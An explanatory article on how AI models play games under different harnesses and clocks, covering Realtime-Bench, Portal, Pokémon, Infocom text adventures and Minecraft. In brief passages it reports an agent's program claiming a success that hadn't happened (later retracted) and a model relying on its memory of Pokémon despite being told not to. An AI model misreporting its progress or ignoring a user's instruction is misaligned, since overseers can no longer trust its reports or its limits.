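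A more helpful harness can make up for some of these weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach the first checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal, but it had finished the very similar Pokémon Blue with a harness that supplied maps, a pathfinding tool and game-specific hints.

### Newer models against three clocks

By late 2026, delay had become a much larger part of the problem. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported results in October for 12 newer models on 50 short tasks. Twenty are games, such as steering a snake to eat five apples. The other 30 take place on simulated websites and include tasks such as winning a live auction without going over a price limit. The harness gives the model a list of the on-screen items it can interact with, so the test relies less on vision than VideoGameBench does.

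Tang and colleagues ran six of the models under three clocks. Under the live clock, the task continues while the model thinks. Under the paused clock, it waits. The third clock ignores the speed of the hardware and charges for the length of the model's output, which they count in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The delay in seconds is

Δt = n / κ

where n is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts and κ is the exchange rate, 64 tokens per second in the main experiments. A model that writes 320 tokens of reasoning and commands therefore acts five seconds late, even if its servers produced them in one second.

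These are the shares of tasks that two of the models completed at high reasoning effort:

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Live clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Compared with the paused clock, Claude Opus 5 scored 40 points lower under the token clock and 56 points lower under the live clock. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the drops were 36 and 46 points. Servers that ran at the token clock's speed would therefore recover less than a third of the loss. To recover the rest, the models would have to think less before acting or produce tokens much faster than 64 per second.

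Higher reasoning effort improved the results of all six models when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when the clock kept running while they thought. Jev 1.13 decides in less than a second, but it completed only 8% of tasks on all three of its live attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the best live results. Its success rate reached 44%, and it completed 36% of tasks on all three attempts.

The study also tested 27 people, who played live. They succeeded 72% of the time in games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time, perhaps because they needed more time to read unfamiliar rules, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time. Weighted by the number of tasks, people scored about 33% overall, below Astra's 44%. This ranking depends on the mix of tasks, and people would have scored higher than Astra if there had been 30 games and 20 web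 tasks.

### Portal in 24 hours

In Valve's puzzle game Portal, the player opens two linked holes in walls, floors or ceilings, enters one and comes out of the other. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra played the game from beginning to end. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an AI enthusiast known as CozyBlaze set up the run. It took 3,336 tool calls (requests from the model to the software around it). At OpenAI's usage prices it would have cost $571.18, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it.

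The harness froze the game while Astra generated its next inputs. It supplied screenshots and the position of the player's character, and when Astra sent a sequence of inputs, it unfroze the game and carried them out. The game ran for about two of the 24 hours. Each tool call took 26 seconds on average, and the game ran for about two of those seconds.

The run is good evidence that a general model can now carry out a long chain of actions in a 3D space. In 2025, models couldn't reach the first checkpoint of Doom II, another 3D game, even with pauses. But the Portal harness removed the need for quick reactions, such as placing the next portal while falling. The position data also reduced how much the model had to work out by sight, and may have prevented mistakes like the one in Zelda, where models ignored where their character was standing. The technology site tbreak adds that the setup used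 Astra's updated context management system to retain information over the long run.

Astra played without a walkthrough or scripted help, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model finishes Valve's Portal on its own*. But Portal came out in 2007, and players have published solutions to all its puzzles, so Astra may have remembered some of them from training instead of working them out. Testing it on new puzzles with the same rules would help distinguish these possibilities. CozyBlaze doesn't regard the run as a benchmark, which is sensible, since one successful run doesn't establish a success rate and no humans played under the same conditions.

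### World of Warcraft without the screen

A month later, GPT-6 Astra completed the starting area for orc characters in World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game from 2004, without seeing any images of the game. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that this took 40 minutes and that the model's character never died. The model played on a private server through agent-wow, an open-source program that connects a model to the game.

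*GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (克雷西, 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives more detail. Agent-wow has no built-in functions for fighting, finding a path or accepting quests, so Astra had to build what it needed. It selected 28 types of message that the server sends to players' computers, and wrote a Python script that turned them into a constantly updated model of the world. When a boar ran towards it, Astra received the boar's coordinates, direction, speed and health rather than an image. It also wrote a program that calculated routes from the server's navigation files. In a few places those files marked a path where there should have been a wall, and Astra walked through.

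Astra got the requirements of every quest, and the locations of the characters involved, from the server's database. The developer compares this to a person spending hours with an online guide. The run is a weak test of playing an unfamiliar game because the database left very little to explore or discover, and the enemies in a starting area are easy.

The run is much stronger evidence of programming ability, because Astra built its own tools for perception and navigation after a single prompt from the developer. This approach may also get around the delay problem, since a script can follow the game continuously while the model that wrote it is still thinking about the next quest.

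克雷西 is also impressed that Astra learned new skills before entering the last cave and took on two quests there at once, though the prompt didn't mention either tactic. Astra may have inferred these tactics from the quest data, but players have been recommending such tactics online for two decades.

### Should the game wait?

Pausing the game is the fairer way to compare how well models reason. A model's response time depends on its hardware, the load on its servers and the internet connection, so its live score could rise just because its developer bought better chips. Chollet's objection to measuring reaction time applies here too. A paused test also gives the same result next year, even if the model runs on different machines.

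A model that sees only a still image of a paused game may not be able to tell how things are moving. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) addresses this by running the game for 80 to 800 milliseconds, pausing it, and giving the model three to six frames from that window. Each live minigame has a counterpart that isn't in real time but uses the same window and number of frames, so comparing the two is cleaner than comparing a live game with a single screenshot.

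The argument for testing in real time is that much of the world doesn't pause between a model's actions. In *DrivingBench* (2026), models drove a real Toyota Corolla. The car kept moving while a model prepared its next command, as long as it still had an earlier one to carry out. OpenAI's Astra took a median of 4.9 seconds to send a movement command, and Anthropic's Fable took 22.2. The car typically moved about 4 meters between the last image Astra received and the moment its command took effect. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car covers almost 70 meters in 4.9 seconds.

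Stopping to think also made steering slower. Fable kept stopping and starting, and the Corolla's power steering turns the wheel only once the car is rolling. The wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete most of a turn from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

Many robots can work with at least a short delay. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) tests methods for running robot-control models that need 150 or 206 milliseconds to produce their next movements. Some methods hold the robot still during the delay and others keep it moving, but the delay counts towards the time limit either way. These models are far more specialized than Astra, but they respond more than 20 times as fast as it did in the car.

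Tang and colleagues add that deciding how long to think is an ability. Someone buying one of the last tickets for a concert has to recognize that a decent choice now is better than the perfect choice in ten seconds. A test that pauses the game while the model thinks can't measure this ability, because extra thought does no harm. The token clock can measure it without rewarding faster hardware, although using it means assuming that a token represents the same amount of thought in every model.

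Whether a game should pause while the model thinks depends on what the score is supposed to show. A paused game is a reasonable test of planning or learning, but it isn't enough to show that an AI can do the range of things people can, which includes driving and catching a falling glass. Comparisons with people also have to use the same timing for both. The human players in Realtime-Bench couldn't pause, so nobody knows how far above 72% they would have scored if the games had stopped at every turn.

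## Long games: Pokémon and text adventures

In the Pokémon games, the player explores a world of towns and caves, catches creatures and sends them into turn-based battles. The games suit slow models because almost nothing happens until the player presses a button. A model that thinks for half a minute before each move therefore loses only time, even if the harness never pauses the game.

The games are hard for models because they are long. In Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical games from 1996, the player has to win badges from eight gym leaders, get through a cave called Victory Road and win a last series of battles. This takes people a few dozen hours, and getting past many obstacles depends on something the player saw or missed long before. For example, the player needs a move called Strength to push the boulders in Victory Road. A character in an earlier town gives it in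 return for a set of gold teeth found on the ground in the Safari Zone.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its context window. Thousands of screenshots don't fit, so the harness regularly deletes the older ones, and the model then has to rely on its summaries and notes.

### Claude's first attempts and Gemini's win

In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Claude models try to finish Pokémon Red. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude initially got through a small section of the game in 35,000 actions. Later models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the same obstacles faster but got no further in the story. For months they failed at a gym behind a small tree and at the hideout of a gang called Team Rocket, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from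 Pokémon*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong.

On March 28, 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, started a similar stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, Gemini finished the game on May 2 after 813 hours. Zhang kept changing the harness during the run. A second run, with the final harness and a slightly newer version of the model, took 406.5 hours.

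Other models soon finished in far fewer steps. GPT-5 completed a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, and GPT-5.1 completed the longer and more complex Pokémon Crystal in 9,454. GPT-5.1 took 108 hours, about three times as long as a person. Zhang also compared two Gemini models on Crystal. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden boss, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four.

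### What the harnesses supplied

Zhang describes his harness in Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025). On each turn, Gemini received a screenshot with a grid drawn over it and data from the game's memory, such as the player's position and the state of the team. It also received a text map that filled in as Gemini explored. About every 100 actions, a summary replaced the older messages.

Gemini could call on two copies of itself that had special instructions. One planned routes through mazes, and the other solved the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Every 25 turns, a third copy criticized the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next. Zhang also intervened at times during the first run, and once told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice.

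Some of this help replaced abilities that the game would otherwise have tested. The map recorded where Gemini had been, and the position data gave its current location. Zhang thinks the map is fair because people build a similar map in their heads. But people have to build it themselves, and errors in that mental map are part of what makes the game hard.

Claude had no such map, and its screenshots had less detailed labels, but its harness included a tool that walked the character to a chosen place, which Gemini's lacked. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, from spring 2025, puts Gemini's run at about 68,000 actions and Claude's at about 215,000. The post and Zhang both warn that the two models played under different conditions, so Gemini's lower count is not clear evidence that it played better.

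The next table lists the main runs. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Model and game | Result | Steps | Hours | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | finished May 2025 | 106,505 | 813 | game data, map, helpers, critic; changed during the run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | finished 2025 | – | 406.5 | final version of the same harness |
| GPT-5.1, Crystal | finished late 2025 | 9,454 | 108 | "fairly minimal" |
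| Claude Opus 4.5, Red | stuck in Victory Road | 230,000 | – | labels on the screen, notes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Red | stuck in Victory Road | 30,000 to get there | – | labels on the screen, notes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | finished May 2026 | – | – | the same, plus zoom and saved screenshots |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | finished by June 2026 | – | – | screenshots only |

Even the step counts are not comparable. A step is one decision by the model, which can produce one button press or a long series of them. Hershey let Opus 4.7 send longer series than earlier Claude models could, so it could take fewer steps without playing any better.

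Karten and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving five models the same harness for the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes, and a top speedrunner took 18 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. This threefold variation between runs of the same model with the same harness is a good reason not to read much into any single run in the table.

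### How Claude finally finished

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was the first Claude model to get past the gym and the hideout. It spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, circling the gym, trying to walk through walls and cut through the roof. The small tree it needed to cut down was in plain view. It eventually left and completed the hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

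It then spent over 50,000 steps in an office building looking for a key card. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, the card was on the floor, but the model kept treating items there as worthless. A mansion with switches and barriers took another 112,000 steps. By early 2026 Opus 4.5 had all eight badges but was stuck at the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* adds that the model had left the gold teeth behind on its first visit to the Safari Zone, but later worked out what it was missing and quickly went back for them. The post credits much of the model's progress to persistence at obstacles where a person would have quit.

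Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, but he had also removed some earlier help, including a second copy of Claude that acted as a critic. The model was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig, a move earlier Claude models had used to escape from caves when they got confused, which reset the puzzles inside.

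When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. It did not publish how many steps or attempts this took, or what it cost. For *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze built a similar harness and let Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of the game. The model won its first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

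The run stopped after 2,000 turns, when it had cost $73.50 and the game's clock had advanced by about 19 minutes. qingze assumes that a person takes 25 hours to finish the game, 79 times as long, and expects a full run to cost in the low thousands of dollars. Multiplying $73.50 by 79 gives about $5,800. Both estimates are rough because some parts of the game take models far longer than others.

### A false note

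In qingze's harness, the model writes a summary every 20 turns, and the summary replaces everything before it. The harness keeps only the model's notes unchanged and shows them again on every turn. In an early run, a small model running locally wrote in its notes that "All movement directions fail". It then followed this note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze gave up on the run.

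An error like this is hard to undo because the model sees the note every turn but no longer has the screenshots that might have exposed the mistake. After noting that it can't move, the model may also stop trying, so it may never see evidence that the note is wrong. qingze later added an instruction to treat notes as guesses and to test any claim that the game is stuck.

Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that one false assumption in Opus 4.5's notes could delay it by days, and compares the model to a person with amnesia who relies on written reminders. Losing a true note can set a model back just as much. According to a viewer of the stream, Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch in Victory Road looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

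Claude's note-taking has improved. qingze cites Anthropic's comparison of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into folders and had won three badges.

### Twenty-five games without pictures

It is hard to tell from Pokémon alone whether a model failed because it misread the screen or because it forgot or planned badly. Text adventures help separate these causes because they describe places in words, without pictures. The player types commands such as "open mailbox" or "go north".

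*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures by Infocom, the genre's leading company in the 1980s. The games can take people over 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions. The harness gives the model no tools and keeps the entire history of the game in its context window, so the model doesn't depend on notes. The software saves the game after every command, and the model can return to any earlier point. Being able to go back raised progress by more than 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

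The games keep their own scores, but these often reward exploration more than progress through the story. Phan and colleagues therefore marked checkpoints that a player has to pass to finish each game. The score is the average over the 25 games,

P = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₅) / 25

where each P is the highest percentage of a game's checkpoints that the model had completed at any point. A model that passes 12 of 20 checkpoints and then gets stuck scores 60% for that game.

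Each model played every game twice, for up to 500 steps. In one of the two runs, it also had Infocom's official hint booklets, which give a series of increasingly explicit hints for each puzzle. Here are some of the results from 2025:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
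| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 |

No model finished any game without hints. The study has no human baseline, but Infocom's hint booklets existed because people got stuck too. A score of 38% without help may therefore not be far below what an ordinary player would get.

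Even with hints for every puzzle, GPT-5 left 20 of the 25 games unfinished, averaging 62.5% progress on those 20. The step limit explains only a little of this, since 300 more steps raised its overall progress from 70.0% to 74.7%. The hints can be cryptic, and they don't show the player's location, inventory or previously opened doors.

Models often got these things wrong. In Zork I, they recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In Wishbringer, most of them climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up. In both cases, the information they needed was in the context window. As the history grew past 100,000 tokens, models also became more likely to repeat old actions instead of making a new plan. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a summary by the same team, adds that every leading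 model had trouble with the maze in Zork I.

### Zork with and without a guide

Zork I is the best known of these games. The player explores an underground empire, collects treasures and puts them in a trophy case, for a maximum of 350 points. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models on the game in 40 runs in early 2026. The models could see the whole game so far but had no guide, and a run ended if the character died. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 points. The models averaged less than 10% of the maximum.

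Neither detailed instructions based on the game's manual nor longer reasoning made a noticeable difference, though five runs per setting are too few to rule out a difference. ChatGPT 5.2 returned several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude dropped its lantern to mark its path through the maze, and later entered a dark area without a light. In another run, it put down its treasures to climb a narrow chimney, then walked to the trophy case without them.

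Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* tested models that had the manual, a map and a guide to beating the game. A person with the same material scored the full 350 points in 360 actions. Early models did badly. GPT-4o mini dropped its lantern just before going through a one-way trap door, and waited there for the rest of the run. In August 2025, o3-pro reached 222 points in 348 actions.

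In April 2026, Affine Layer added GPT-5.4 Pro and called it the best model so far. It nearly reached the end, but it had lost 10 points by dying earlier, so it could not get the full score needed for the map that leads to the ending. The results table gives it only 15 points, which must be a mistake if this description is right. At 92 seconds per action, its 400 actions took about ten hours and cost about $130, while the person needed about half an hour.

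Each model in this test played only once, so luck may account for some of the differences. But the improvement from models that couldn't follow a guide at all to one that almost finished is too large to be mostly luck. Newer models may also need less help. In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got far into A Mind Forever Voyaging, another Infocom game, without using code or solvers, according to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026).

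### Poor sight or poor memory?

In NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at the university, says the first difficulty for a model is understanding what the pixels mean. Some Pokémon results support him. Opus 4.7 was not much better than Opus 4.6 in most respects, but it could see the switches in Victory Road, and it finished the game.

The text adventures show that poor vision can't fully explain Claude's failures in Pokémon. The models playing them had no images to misread, yet they still returned to an empty mailbox, misremembered where they had put things and failed to retrace a route. Claude's repeated circling looks much like these errors, and it would probably have continued to some extent even if Claude had seen every screen perfectly.

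The two causes are hard to separate even for a single obstacle. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes Opus 4.6's failure in Victory Road to its inability to see the switches. A viewer disagrees in the comments, reporting that the model often noticed that a switch's tile looked different but dismissed it as decoration, and that it tended to push boulders around before looking for a likely target. On this account, the main problems were poor strategy and not remembering what ordinary items look like. We can't tell from the stream which explanation is right, because Opus 4.7 improved in several ways at once.

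Apart from lacking pictures, text adventures also differ from Pokémon in that their puzzles are more obscure and one mistake can make a game impossible to win. A better experiment would give the same model the same Pokémon game twice, once as screenshots and once as complete text descriptions. If the model got stuck in the same places both times, poor vision would not be the reason.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

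Players have published maps and step-by-step solutions, called walkthroughs, for all of these games. qingze's logs contain evidence that Fable 5 had already learned some of this material. At turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect Oak's Parcel in Viridian City, but the game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. The on-screen text was in Chinese, but the model used the English place names in its notes and reasoning. qingze had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but it evidently did so anyway.

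qingze argues that the model's fluency came from memory more than from sight, and cites a second test. With the same harness and model, also in Chinese, Fable 5 failed to cross an early route in Pokémon Crystal in 763 turns and three attempts. Its knowledge of Crystal seemed much vaguer. The argument is plausible but rests on one failure, which may have had more to do with the layout of that route. Crystal has plenty of walkthroughs too, and two other models have finished it.

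Gerrits draws the opposite conclusion about Zork, that the low scores suggest little or no contamination. But a model trained on a solution can still fail to carry it out. The early models in Affine Layer's test were given a complete guide and still got stuck, so a low score is very weak evidence of what was in the training data.

A model can get full marks on an exam question by writing down a memorized answer, but a walkthrough helps only if the player knows which part of it applies now. Karten and colleagues similarly argue that turning knowledge of Pokémon into thousands of good decisions is very different from recalling an answer. Memory can also mislead a model. In later Pokémon games, the buildings where players heal their team have red roofs, but in the colored version of Red that Claude plays, one of these buildings has a blue roof, and every model at first mistakes it for a shop.

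Contamination makes a failure more informative, because a model that has read about the game can't have failed only because the game was unfamiliar. Claude's 8,000 steps around the gym are therefore good evidence that it was weak at using what it knew and saw. But contamination makes a success less informative. Fable 5's completion of FireRed shows that it can keep a long series of actions on track with very little help, which no earlier Claude model had managed. It doesn't show that Fable 5 could find its way through a world that nobody has described online. qingze plans to test that next on a map the model can't have memorized. One option is a version of the game with altered geography, where the road the model remembers would lead to the wrong town.

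## Open-ended play in Minecraft

Unlike Pokémon, which gives every player the same story and map, Minecraft has no story and generates new terrain for each world. The player starts with nothing in a landscape of blocks, and can dig up almost any block and place it somewhere else. The new terrain reduces contamination, because text about Minecraft in a model's training data doesn't show where the nearest iron is in a new world. But the rules are the same in every world, and players have documented them thoroughly.

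Minecraft players choose their own goals. Some build railways or cathedrals, others keep farms, and the game doesn't score any of it. In *Strong CogSci*, Lebiere, Bothell and colleagues proposed Minecraft as a test of human-like intelligence, partly because it allows such open-ended behavior. They also wanted a test in which players have to adapt in real time and work with people and other AI agents.

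The game does have an ending of sorts, which players reach by defeating a monster called the Ender Dragon, though many never try. Hawking (2026), a reporter, admits in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* that he hadn't really known anyone could "beat" Minecraft. The dragon is convenient for testers because it is either dead or alive, and killing it takes a long chain of preparations.

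### From bare hands to the Ender Dragon

The usual route has eight main steps:

1. Collect wood by hand, make a wooden pickaxe and use it to mine stone.
2. Make a stone pickaxe, mine iron ore and smelt it into iron for better tools and a bucket.
3. Build a frame of obsidian, a hard rock that forms where water meets lava, and light it. This opens a portal to the Nether, a dangerous underworld.
4. Find a fortress in the Nether and kill monsters called blazes, whose rods can be ground into blaze powder.
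5. Kill tall monsters called Endermen for their pearls.
6. Combine powder and pearls into Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure.
7. Find the portal in the stronghold and fill its frame with up to twelve eyes. This opens the way to the End, where the dragon lives.
8. Destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon, then kill it.

In Minecraft, a player who skips a step usually can't continue. For example, a wooden pickaxe can't mine diamonds, so *MCU* (2023), a large collection of Minecraft tasks, excludes "mine diamond with a wooden pickaxe".

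For years, AI agents worked on the early part of this chain. Scientific American reports that Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent, needed about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. This comparison includes the time Dreamer spent learning the game from scratch but not the experts' earlier practice. The computer scientist Jeff Clune told the magazine that killing the dragon was an even bigger goal.

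### 141 hours with ordinary controls

In September 2026, Vals AI had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft through ordinary computer controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, the test lasted 141 hours and Astra got further than any previous AI system. It collected valuable items for the late game and stored them in a chest. Then a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed both the chest and Astra's bed. A player who dies reappears at their bed, so Astra lost its base as well as its equipment. It later spent several hours only farming potatoes.

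Food restores health in Minecraft, so growing some is a sensible first step for a player who has lost everything. After several hours, though, the model should have gone back to collecting iron. It kept pursuing a subgoal that no longer served the main goal, much as Claude kept circling a gym in Pokémon. Tom's Hardware calls the Minecraft episode a human lapse in motivation, but the events don't require that explanation.

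The world was still there after the explosion, including any mines and portals Astra had made, so a second attempt at the same steps should have been faster than the first. The article is therefore wrong to suggest that the explosion reset Astra's progress to zero. The run is better evidence that Astra is weak at recovering from a setback than that it can't reach the late game.

### Four agents and 605 deaths

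A month later, a team of AI agents killed the dragon. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe how Google DeepMind put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a randomly generated world. The difficulty was set to Easy, so monsters attacked but did less damage, and hunger couldn't kill a player. The agents received a one-paragraph objective and no advice on strategy. Researchers could stop the run at any time but did not intervene.

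| Time since the first program | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One agent proposes a division of labor |
| 1 h 42 min | The team lights a portal to the Nether |
| 5 h 30 min | The team has 15 Enderman pearls in a shared chest |
| 10 h 46 min | One agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The team opens the portal to the End |
| about 21 h | One agent points out that crystals are healing the dragon |
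| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

To find the stronghold, an agent threw two Eyes of Ender from different places and recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds. Each flight gives a line on the map that starts at a point P and runs in a direction u. The stronghold should be where the two lines cross, so the agent's program solved

P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

for the two distances t₁ and t₂. The answer was a point 1.3 kilometers from the team's village, and it was only 43 meters from the actual portal room. Human players use the same trick, but they usually estimate the directions by eye.

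Having four players also protected the team from the kind of loss that ruined Astra's run. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. Two agents told a third exactly where the dropped eyes were and when they would vanish, and it picked them up with two and a half minutes left.

The last step took nearly 14 hours, about half of the run, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. For almost eight of those hours, the dragon kept healing to full health as the agents fought it. Every guide to the fight tells players to start by destroying the crystals that heal the dragon. Faldor and colleagues say that the model knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, so it had almost certainly read this advice. As in Pokémon, the model had trouble using what it knew when it needed to.

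The four agents died 605 times in 109 hours of combined play, about 27 hours each, so each agent died about once every 11 minutes. Some of the deaths were deliberate. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void so that they would reappear at their beds and the End would reset, a shortcut that people use too. Monsters caused most of the other deaths. In Minecraft's survival mode, a dead player comes back and can often recover what they dropped, but this team would have had no chance in Hardcore mode, where a single death is final.

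Faldor and colleagues report that people take a median of 45 hours to finish the game, and that the record for a randomly generated world is under seven minutes. The team finished in less time than the median player but used more than twice as many player-hours. Neither human figure is a good baseline, because the 45 hours probably include time spent building houses, and people who finish in seven minutes have practiced for years.

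The run cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices, or $1,040 at its standard prices.

### Programs instead of key presses

The Gemini agents played by writing short JavaScript programs, without seeing images of the game or pressing keys. A program might, for example, walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, carried out each program in the game. The agent then read a text report of its position, health and inventory, along with any error messages, and wrote the next program. Together the agents wrote 2,783 programs before the dragon died.

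Mineflayer makes the game easier. It gives the exact position of nearby blocks, including those behind solid rock, so an agent can find ore that a person would have to dig for. It also reports the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behavior phase. An add-on plans routes around obstacles. An agent with these tools has to explore much less than a person does, and it can't misread the screen as models did in Doom II and Zelda.

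Programs also reduce the number of decisions. At one key press per second, 109 hours of play would have required about 390,000 key presses, but the four agents called the model only about 24,000 times. Minecraft didn't pause during these calls, but half of the agents' programs ran for more than 33 seconds, and a program could respond to events at the speed of the game while it ran.

On the other hand, a program can't detect that its plan no longer makes sense unless its author anticipated that case. One second after an agent burned to death, its program reported to the team that the agent was coming back with twelve blaze powder. Another program reported a success that hadn't happened, which the agent retracted two minutes later. Overall, 22% of the programs ended in an error.

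Programs gave the agents a good way to keep what they learned. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent found a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items and told the others how to avoid it. The fix later appeared in 655 programs by all four agents. An agent also has a better chance of finding a mistake in a program than in a note, because a faulty program often produces an error message. A false note can mislead a model for a long time, as one did in qingze's Pokémon run.

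A test that doesn't provide a library like Mineflayer helps show how much such a library contributes. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write programs that play 16 browser games, such as Snake, Tetris and Flappy Bird. Each program has to work out the state of the game from the pixels on the screen and play without further help from the model.

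Tong and colleagues score two abilities separately. The observation score measures how accurately the model's code extracts the state of the game and makes it available. The strategy score measures how well the model's program plays when the testers supply code that reads the screen correctly. The joint score is

joint = observation × strategy

The best model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 0.47 for observation and 0.562 for strategy, which gives a joint score of about 0.265. The average joint score was 0.155. In games like Flappy Bird, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.639 for strategy but only 0.24 for observation, so it could write a decent player for these games if it was given code that handled observation.

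The joint score is only a rough guide to how the complete programs would play. A program that gets half the screen wrong might play half as well, or it might crash into the first obstacle. The test also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so it doesn't show what Gemini 4 Argon could do under the same rules. But the results suggest that Mineflayer removed one of the hardest parts of the task. Faldor and colleagues agree that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

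As with the Pokémon runs, the setups differ too much to show which model plays better. Astra used ordinary controls and played alone, while each Gemini agent had a programming library and three teammates.

### What one success can establish

The Gemini run shows that a general-purpose model can pursue one goal through thousands of dependent steps for more than a day, which a skeptic could have denied before October 2026. One success is enough to prove that this is possible, and the server's log records this one.

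The run says much less about how often such a team would succeed. Suppose its true chance of success is p. The chance of n successes in n independent runs is pⁿ. If we rule out values of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, the lowest remaining value is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

With one success in one run, the lower limit on the success rate is 5%, so a team that fails 19 times out of 20 could still have produced this result on its only try. Ten successes in ten runs would raise the lower limit to 74%. At $520 to $1,040 per run, that test would cost $5,200 to $10,400, which Google can afford.

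A successful run is weaker evidence if the testers selected it from many attempts. A group that makes 20 attempts with a 5% chance each has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and it may publish only that one. Faldor and colleagues say that theirs was the first launch they tried, which makes it considerably better evidence. Selection can also occur when no group hides its failures, because hobbyists who fail to beat a game rarely write about it.

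A long run also provides evidence beyond its final result. The agents recovered from hundreds of deaths and reached the dragon repeatedly, which is hard to explain by luck alone. But these events are not independent, because the agents shared one world and one set of notes. They might also have done much worse in a world with no village or lava near the starting point.

Other agents had killed the dragon shortly before. Faldor and colleagues mention a single Claude Opus 5 agent that did so on September 15, 2026, on Normal difficulty, using 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft. Another project killed it on Peaceful difficulty, in a world chosen for speedruns, by combining a planner with a model that selected actions. Google DeepMind's claim to be first therefore depends on its conditions, which were a random world and no game-specific tools beyond the standard library. The three successes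 together make it less likely that any one was a fluke, but they don't give a success rate, because the setups differ and nobody has counted the failures.

More runs in Minecraft wouldn't show whether the ability carries over to other games. Gemini 4 Argon knew both the game and Mineflayer from its training data, and Faldor and colleagues say that their run doesn't test play in a game the model has never seen. The agents also had a web search tool. None of their game programs used the web, and they didn't mention it in their chat, but they could have searched without a game program, so this is only indirect evidence that they didn't. A better test would change the rules, for instance so that blaze powder no longer opens the way to the End, and measure how long the team takes to find out what does.

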